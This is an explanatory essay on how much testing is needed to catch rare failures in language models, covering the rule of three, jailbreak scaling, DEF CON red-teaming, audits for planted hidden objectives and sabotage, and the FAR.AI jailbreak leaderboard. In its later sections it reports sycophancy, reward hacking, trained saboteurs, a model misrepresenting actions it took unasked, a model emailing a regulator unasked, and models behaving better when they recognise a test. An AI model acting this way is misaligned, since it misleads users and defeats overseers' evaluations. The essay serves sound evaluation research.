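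## How the chance of seeing a failure grows with the number of attempts

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, on average. Each conversation starts fresh, so none affects the next, and the chance of failure, *p*, is always the same. One conversation has a 0.9999 chance of going well. Two have a chance of 0.9999 × 0.9999, and *n* have a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is what remains:

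1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure, if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If an attempt is a single prompt and reply, a person can make about fifty in a ninety-minute session. It would take 600 such sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. When the number of attempts is small, doubling it nearly doubles the chance of seeing the failure. The gains shrink as the number grows, and the chance of missing the failure is still more than a third after 10,000 attempts.

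### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually have the opposite problem. They have seen no failures in *n* attempts and want to know how high *p* could still be. One way to set a limit is to find the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no failures in n attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 attempts without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

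Fifty attempts without a failure set an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate but don't estimate the rate itself. The same result could come from a model that never fails or from one that fails one time in twenty.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age. Likewise, if a language model shows no failures in 3,000 attempts, 100 of them in Welsh, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% overall but 3% for Welsh.

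For very low failure rates, the rule requires an impossible amount of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software for systems such as aircraft controls, where the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight may have to be as low as one in a billion. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure isn't enough to estimate a rate.

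Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers fix each bug, and extrapolate. For one program, this method predicted that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two will almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Similarly, if two safeguards on a language model each miss one attack in a thousand, both will miss the same attack one time in a million only if their misses are unrelated.

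Evaluators of language models can test faster than NASA's engineers, because they can send millions of prompts without waiting for a flight to end. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very low failure rates can be measured for systems that are quick to test and rarely receive input, but popular chatbots receive input constantly. Three million attempts without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million, which still allows a thousand failures a day if the system receives a billion daily requests. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

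### When some prompts fail more often than others

So far *p* has been the same for every attempt. In reality, one wording of a dangerous request may succeed one time in ten and another one time in 10,000. This variation matters a great deal if a tester keeps repeating the same prompts, but hardly at all if each attempt uses a fresh, randomly chosen prompt, because then only the average of *p* counts.

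Suppose that in a large set of prompts, a quarter fail on 10% of attempts, a quarter on 1%, a quarter on 0.1% and a quarter on 0.01%, for an average of about 2.8%. The table shows the share of prompts that would not yet have failed after a given number of attempts each, and what that share would be if every prompt failed at the average rate.

| Tries per prompt | No failure yet, if all prompts fail 2.8% of the time | No failure yet, in the mixed set |
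|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 75% | 81% |
| 100 | 6% | 57% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 32% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 9% |

In the mixed set, the prompts that fail easily soon do so, leaving the ones that rarely fail. A tester who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times has only a 43% chance of seeing a failure, while one who tries 100 different prompts once each has a 94% chance. Spreading attempts over many prompts is therefore a better way to find out whether a model fails at all. Repeating a prompt is useful for measuring how often that prompt fails.

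For any single prompt, the chance of not seeing the outcome in *n* attempts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shrinks exponentially. But in earlier experiments on jailbreaks and mathematics problems, the average of this chance over many prompts fell much more slowly. It followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the average by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of variation to explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

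Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the data from those experiments, which included 159 harmful requests put to several leading models and 128 mathematics problems given to a family of smaller ones. The decline was exponential for each request and problem, as the formula predicts. They proved that the average follows a power law only if enough prompts have a tiny *p*, and that the number of such prompts determines how fast the average declines.

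Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the jailbreak experiments, with success against it rising faster than any power law. The explanation also fits this case, because every request eventually succeeded against Llama, so there were no persistently failing requests to slow the rise in the average.

A common way to describe such variation is the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a small *a* means that many prompts have a *p* close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the share of prompts that have not yet failed after *n* tries each. For large *n* it is approximately

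*C* × *n*⁻ᵃ

where *C* is a constant that depends on *a* and *b*: Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*), with Γ standing for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4, about 26% of the prompts are left after 100 tries, 11% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. Halving the remainder takes nearly six times as many tries.

Evaluators can use the formula to predict the results of a large test from a small one. They estimate *a* from the number of successes per prompt, then multiply the share of prompts with no success after *n* tries by (*n*/*N*)ᵃ to get the share with none after *N*. Using 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

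Which of two attacks works better on a model can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. An evaluator who gives every attack one try may therefore rank them in the wrong order. The fitted values of *a* and *b* apply to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and a different set of requests may need different values.

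### The chance that the next attempt shows something new

The formulas above apply to a failure the tester can name in advance. Testers also want to know whether there are kinds of failure they haven't seen yet. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, based on an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next attempt will show a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If 2,000 conversations have revealed 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of these appeared only once, the estimated chance is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

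This works because we can treat a conversation picked at random from the 2,000 as if it came last. It would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in none of the others, which is true of just 12.

Marcel Böhme brought the method to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which compares testing to a biologist's search for new species. In his main example, a fuzzer (a tool that automatically tests a program with random inputs) ran on an image decoder and recorded the path each input took through the code.

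After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, and a crashing input would have counted as new, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance of a crash.

The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide to how rare new paths had become. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become about ten times rarer.

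The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer could have generated. It could be made without any crashes because the fuzzer also sorted harmless behaviour into kinds. A tester who records only failures and has seen none in 50 attempts would get an estimate of zero, which is far too optimistic. The rule of three works better in that case.

The estimate can also be far off in small tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln 80/*n*) for any mixture of common and rare kinds. For 2,000 conversations, that limit is 11 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.6% is nearly useless as a guarantee. Reducing the limit to one point takes about 257,000 conversations. The typical error may be much smaller, since the limit covers the worst case.

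Developers who keep checking the estimate and stop when it looks low are likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it.

The method works like a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least 1%. Each attempt that finds no new kind of failure increases the gambler's money by 1%, and finding one wipes out nearly all of it. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. A developer can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars. With no new kinds of failure, that takes about 300 attempts, the same number as under the rule of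 three.

A single early discovery would ruin this gambler, and new discoveries become less likely as testing goes on, so Li and colleagues spread the money over bets of different sizes that start at different times. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checking, and even tighter than an uncorrected one, which is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance.

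The developer decides what counts as a new failure. Li and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. The basic guarantee requires tests drawn at random from the tasks that users will bring. An extension allows a different mix if the developer knows how it differs. Exploratory testers choose each test based on what the last one showed, and nobody knows how likely they were to choose it, so the guarantee doesn't cover their work.

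### The rising cost of new discoveries

When failures differ widely in how often they occur, each new one takes more testing to find than the last. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines could find the same vulnerabilities in half the time. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional one, so the number needed grew exponentially.

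In one benchmark, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. To illustrate how many machines new discoveries take, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs using 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million and finds five more in a month. Once Google fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

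The formula for a single failure explains the pattern. If failure *i* has a chance *pᵢ* per attempt, the expected number of failures found after *n* attempts is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all failures. Each failure will almost certainly be missed in far fewer than 1/*pᵢ* attempts and almost certainly be seen in far more. If the chances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in ten to one in a billion, every tenfold increase in attempts exposes a similar number of new failures. In the mixed set of prompts, going from 10 attempts to 100 exposed about another quarter, as did going from 100 to 1,000.

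Böhme and Falk don't claim that the effort required always grows this way. It would not if all failures were equally likely or only one were left. For some programs, extra machines helped even less. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. Böhme and Falk also rescaled the time in records of long campaigns rather than running thousands of machines. This assumes that extra machines could share every discovery instantly and without overhead.

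In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that learned from their own discoveries but did not share them performed little better than 32 that learned nothing. Those that shared discoveries performed much better, though reaching each new piece of code still required exponentially more machines. Practitioners who commented on the results argued that improving the fuzzer would be more worthwhile than adding machines, since a smarter fuzzer can reduce the effort needed to find a difficult bug by orders of magnitude.

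The result is more relevant to automated testing that draws prompts from one fixed source than to human testers of language models, who change their approach as they learn and so can't be expected to follow the same curve. Running ten times as many prompts from one source may reveal only a few new kinds of failure, and a different source could reveal more.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

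Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from a test that produced none.

Testers start by measuring, for each prompt, the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a short test might still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing that behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. If they have access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, they can calculate the chance of a specific harmful reply without seeing the model produce it.

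Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so the forecast depends on how quickly the highest probability of failure rises as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability of failure, *p*, to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

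As an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The straight line means that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, here two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
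| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Although no tester has seen the model fail, the developer would learn that 100,000 similar prompts probably include one that makes it fail about once in 60 tries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts instead of the worst ten.

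Some forecasts fell far outside even the wide margin of a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests also used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful help in general. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. Its forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its tries.

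The method did better at predicting whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose an answer that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error in estimating the worst probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it acts on its own.

Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance of at least one harmful reply across an entire deployment. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

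The forecasts were also used to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts. They picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

All of this assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers adjust their prompts to the model and that users find new uses for it. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of prompts they had tested, so a forecast for billions of prompts is an extrapolation. A developer could reasonably treat a forecast of failures as a warning, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence, because the ten worst prompts in a small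 test may all be of a kind that attackers have already abandoned.

### Zero chance before the onset

In runs shorter than a failure's onset, *p* is exactly zero, and so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, however large *n* is.

The rule of three then gives a number that is correct but easy to misuse. For the shop whose model forgets the 30-day limit on returns after 40 turns, 600 clean ten-turn conversations give an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate. This bound applies only to ten-turn conversations, and the model might fail in every 100-turn conversation. Sixty clean 100-turn conversations contain the same number of turns and give a higher bound, 5%, but it covers conversations in which the failure can happen.

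The other methods have the same limitation. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that another attempt of the same length will show something new. A forecast from short prompts extrapolates from probabilities that the missing failure did not affect.

If the chance of failure rises gradually during a run, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage, which Butler and Finelli say takes even more testing than a constant rate would. Medical researchers face this problem with side effects that take time to appear. For any trial that found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied "and for how long", and how thoroughly they looked.

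### Judging errors in large tests

A human or automated judge also has to decide whether each reply is a failure. In 30,000 attempts, a failure rate of one in 10,000 should produce about three real failures. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, there will also be about 600 false alarms, so only about one in 200 flagged replies will be a real failure. A person who spent two minutes on each flagged reply would need about 20 hours to check them all.

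The proportion is just as bad in a small test, but it causes less trouble there because fifty attempts produce only about one false alarm, which the tester can read and dismiss. A second automatic judge with the same error rate would reduce the 600 false alarms to 12 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. The mistakes are probably related, since a reply that confuses one judge may well confuse another.

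The judge's false alarms especially distort scores that count a prompt as broken after one success in many tries. If the judge has a 2% false-alarm rate, a prompt that never produces a harmful reply has an 87% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 tries. In 392 tries, the number in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, an apparent success is almost certain. Forecasts can also include the judge's mistakes. Feng and colleagues' predicted success rates do, because they treat the attack, the reply and the judge's decision as one random event.

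Judges also miss real failures, which makes the upper limit from the rule of three too low. If a judge recognises only 60% of failures, 30,000 attempts with none flagged count as only 18,000, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,000. A false alarm that looks like a new kind of failure raises the Good-Turing estimate, while putting two different failures in the same category may lower it.

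People can't read every reply in a test of this size, so Li and colleagues extended their method to combine an automatic judge with human checks on some of the replies. The upper limit remains valid even though the judge makes mistakes.

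## What brief probing of language models catches

Some failures take very little testing to find. Inie and colleagues report that in the months after ChatGPT appeared, people were publishing failures within hours of each big company's release of a new model. These reports don't show how often a short session finds one, because people rarely mention unsuccessful attempts. A public contest in 2023 recorded both successful and unsuccessful attempts.

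### The DEF CON contests

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON in Las Vegas could spend fifty minutes trying to make chatbots misbehave. They tested eight models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a sum wrongly or describe a law that doesn't exist. Participants submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded.

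The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. Judges accepted 2,702 of the submissions, or 42% (the slides give 45%). That comes to 1.2 accepted submissions per participant, or about 15 per hundred conversations. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%.

The credit card challenge attracted the most conversations, 2,350. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a participant jumping up after tricking a chatbot into revealing a credit card number. Recognising that success takes no expertise. The least popular challenge, with 191 conversations, was to show that a model treated similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently, which requires comparing at least two replies. These counts reflect what people chose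 to try, so they don't measure how hard each failure was to produce.

The rules also limited what participants could find. Five of the challenges on false information required errors that judges could check on Wikipedia, so a mistake that only a specialist would notice didn't count. Conversations averaged fewer than five turns (9.4 messages, including the model's replies), so a failure that takes forty turns to appear had almost no chance of showing up.

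In 2024, the organisers replaced the eight models with a single openly available model, OLMo, which had a separate safety filter. They also redefined the flaws participants had to find as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing what a model should and shouldn't do. The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer to such a question doesn't show a violation, since the model could fail to refuse one in twenty and still meet that standard.

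Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. He first got one dangerous answer out of the model, which earned him a small bounty after he added some statistics. He then got the model to agree with common misconceptions about the law, but he had to read every reply closely to tell whether it was wrong. So he asked for help with laws he had made up. Any summary of a law that doesn't exist must be false, which let him recognise the failure at a glance.

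Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts, and the judges asked for twenty. The organisers eventually added a warning about professional advice to the model card. Shea-Blymyer had found the problem by improvising, but he needed repeated tests to show that it was more than an accident. According to CSET, the judges worked through the whole weekend evaluating reports by hand.

### The GPT-4o update

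Informal testing can also catch a failure that nobody has written a test for. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before the release. The model did well on prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users who were given it in a trial seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and nobody explicitly raised it during the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style.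 The company released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake seemed to be giving the metrics more weight than the vibe checks.

The user trial had a particular weakness. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI uses the same kind of feedback to judge its trials. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in both training and trials.

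This case is good evidence that people can notice a problem before they can name it. It is weaker evidence that they can do so in *brief* testing, because OpenAI says its testers spend "significant time" with each model. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every release, their warning was less informative than it looks in hindsight. A follow-up session aimed at finding out what had changed in the model's tone might have helped them identify the specific problem.

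OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release because of such qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider letting volunteers try some updates early.

### Looking for planted faults

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how many failures the testers missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a known fault and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a model that had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams found the objective.

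Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people can't try again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, which it describes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Mäntylä and Itkonen found something similar with several hurried testers. However, Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same model, so they may do worse on others. The agents also relied heavily on tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data, which someone with only a chat window doesn't have.

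Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often ordinary chat reveals a behaviour planted in a language model. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and also trained them not to admit to it. An agent questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

| Planted behaviour | When it appears | Found through chat alone |
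|---|---|---|
| Flattery | All the time | Reliably |
| Withholding information to protect animals | When a user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | When a user makes a mistake | 17 of 64 runs |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | When the topic is a specific law | 1 of 16 runs |
| Giving only positive feedback | When the user is an Anthropic researcher | Rarely |

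*The figure for AI regulation covers only one of the four ways in which the models were trained.*

Brief probing works well for a failure like flattery, which happens often, shows in a single reply and is recognisable without a reference answer. A failure that lacks any of these features is harder to find:

- Few testers would think of posing as an Anthropic researcher, so they would rarely see the one-sided feedback.
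- One planted behaviour made a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. A single reply can't show an increase.
- Another made a model write code that passed the tests for an impossible problem without solving it. A tester who checks only whether the code passes will think it works.

The animal-welfare result shows that a failure can depend on the topic and still be easy to find, presumably because the agent often raised that topic. Pursuing the wrong topic can also mislead testers. In one experiment, when the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It found the deferential models much more often (41 of 64 runs) but the animal-welfare models less often (37 of 64). After reading the summaries, it questioned the model directly about a third as much, and half of the time it was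 following up ideas from Petri.

### Automated audits

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets researchers test ideas about a model's behaviour "in minutes", according to its announcement, *Petri*. A researcher briefly describes a scenario. One language model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the surroundings, such as the files and tools the tested model asks for. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception, sycophancy and other bad behaviour.

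The second version of Petri came with 181 scenarios, which Anthropic ran twice on each model with different auditors. *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Grok 4, a model from xAI, showed a pattern of doing things nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting what it had done. In May 2026, Anthropic released a third version and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri now works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

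In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. Anthropic's own version of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from some 700 scenarios. In a blind test, a researcher given two hours with the results classified all five models correctly.

The automated reports and average scores had pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but summarizing thousands of them obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Two hours were enough to find the saboteurs, but only after extensive automated testing. These models also made no attempt to hide what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues don't claim that the method would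 catch one that did.

Subtler differences may not show up at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare the model GPT-4.1 with four versions of it given extra training. Over 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version, average scores for concerning behaviour were between 2.91 and 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 2.82 for the original. Multiple-choice questions had picked up the differences directly. The paper suggests that short conversations rarely put a model under enough sustained pressure, but it did not test this explanation.

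### The AI Security Leaderboard

The largest recent comparison of quick, simple attacks comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, which tested the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built attacks from 67 known techniques, most of them from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

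Each attempt was brief. The model received one message, sometimes with a follow-up written in advance, and nobody adjusted the attack in response to its replies. The campaign as a whole was large, however. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues narrowed down the combinations in three stages:

1. They tried every combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least four. This alone took 60,000 prompts per model.
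2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the domain, again requiring success on at least half.
3. They tried what was left on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
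| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Knowing which techniques tend to work therefore made each attempt about 12 times as productive against Grok and 26 times as productive against Gemini. But random search was enough to distinguish the two weaker models from the two stronger ones. Repeating the requests without a jailbreak showed much less. When Timm and colleagues made each of the 360 requests ten times this way, Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none.

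#### What an attack costs

Random search cost an average of $58 for each universal jailbreak against Grok and $278 for each one against Gemini. A jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and random search found none for biology against any of the models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

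A second estimate is for an attacker who needs just one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate also accounts for many successful combinations being near-copies of each other. Outside biology, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

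The choice of method greatly affects the absolute figures but doesn't change the order of the models. For cyberattacks with Grok, the average spending per jailbreak was $24, while the second method gives $206.

For Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could only calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Using the rule of three, they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. This applies to an attacker searching the same collection of techniques with FAR.AI's tools, and someone with a different approach might pay far less.

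#### How reliable the counts are

Three automatic graders scored every reply, and a reply counted as a success only if all three agreed. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the graders. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology.

The counts in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

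The check is less informative for the strongest models. It used the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whose combined 200 replies contained no successful jailbreaks, so it could not show how often the graders would miss one. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depend partly on a miss rate that nobody has measured for such models.

#### Whether the expert found different weaknesses

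Timm and colleagues also ranked the ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain by average success rate, once for the random attacks and once for the expert's. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers concluded that the expert had exploited the same weak points more effectively, without uncovering a different kind of vulnerability.

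This suggests that evaluators can use a low-effort random search to find which domains need more attention. But the expert had little chance to find anything new. Both searches used the same 67 techniques, and the expert had to spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any model. The correlation also gives no information about the two models that resisted every attack.

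The most important restriction is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's replies to improve the next attempt. They explain that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but cost too much to run at this scale. They also tested the models only in chat, not as agents carrying out tasks. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that fails has a serious problem that quick testing can find, but one that passes may still fail against a patient attacker, who may need many hours of expert work.

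### When a model recognises the test

Calculations based on repeated attempts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users, but many models can tell the difference. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some earlier audits with Petri, certain models said they suspected they were being tested in 17–21% of conversations.

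A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore showed each model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2%, GPT-5.5 1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Models probably notice tests less often than these figures suggest when they aren't prompted to look for differences.

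Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations. Fifty test conversations would normally have a 99.5% chance of showing the misbehaviour at least once. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of test conversations, and the chance drops to 22%. If it recognises every test, the chance is zero, however many tests there are. The rule of three would then limit the misbehaviour rate only for conversations that look like tests.

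Short sessions are vulnerable to being recognised as tests because the tester has little time. Someone with five turns to find out whether a model will misuse its access to private files, for example, has to offer it the opportunity almost at once, which may look suspicious. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios so that such opportunities came later and were less obvious, and added a filter to catch implausible behaviour by the auditor. Claude models then showed signs of recognising the test less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. But some models now overlooked the opportunity altogether, so a lack of misbehaviour can also mean that the model never noticed the chance to misbehave.

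Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Models then judged the audit more realistic than real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the most realistic version goes into the conversation. This raised the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 judged more realistic from 10% to 26%. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models. For example, Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work, though it had refused when the auditor stated the harm openly.

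GPT-5.5's score fell. In the original audits it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, but in the realistic ones it no longer did. A crude test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. Recognition alone cannot explain these changes, because the realistic conversations were also longer and more gradual.

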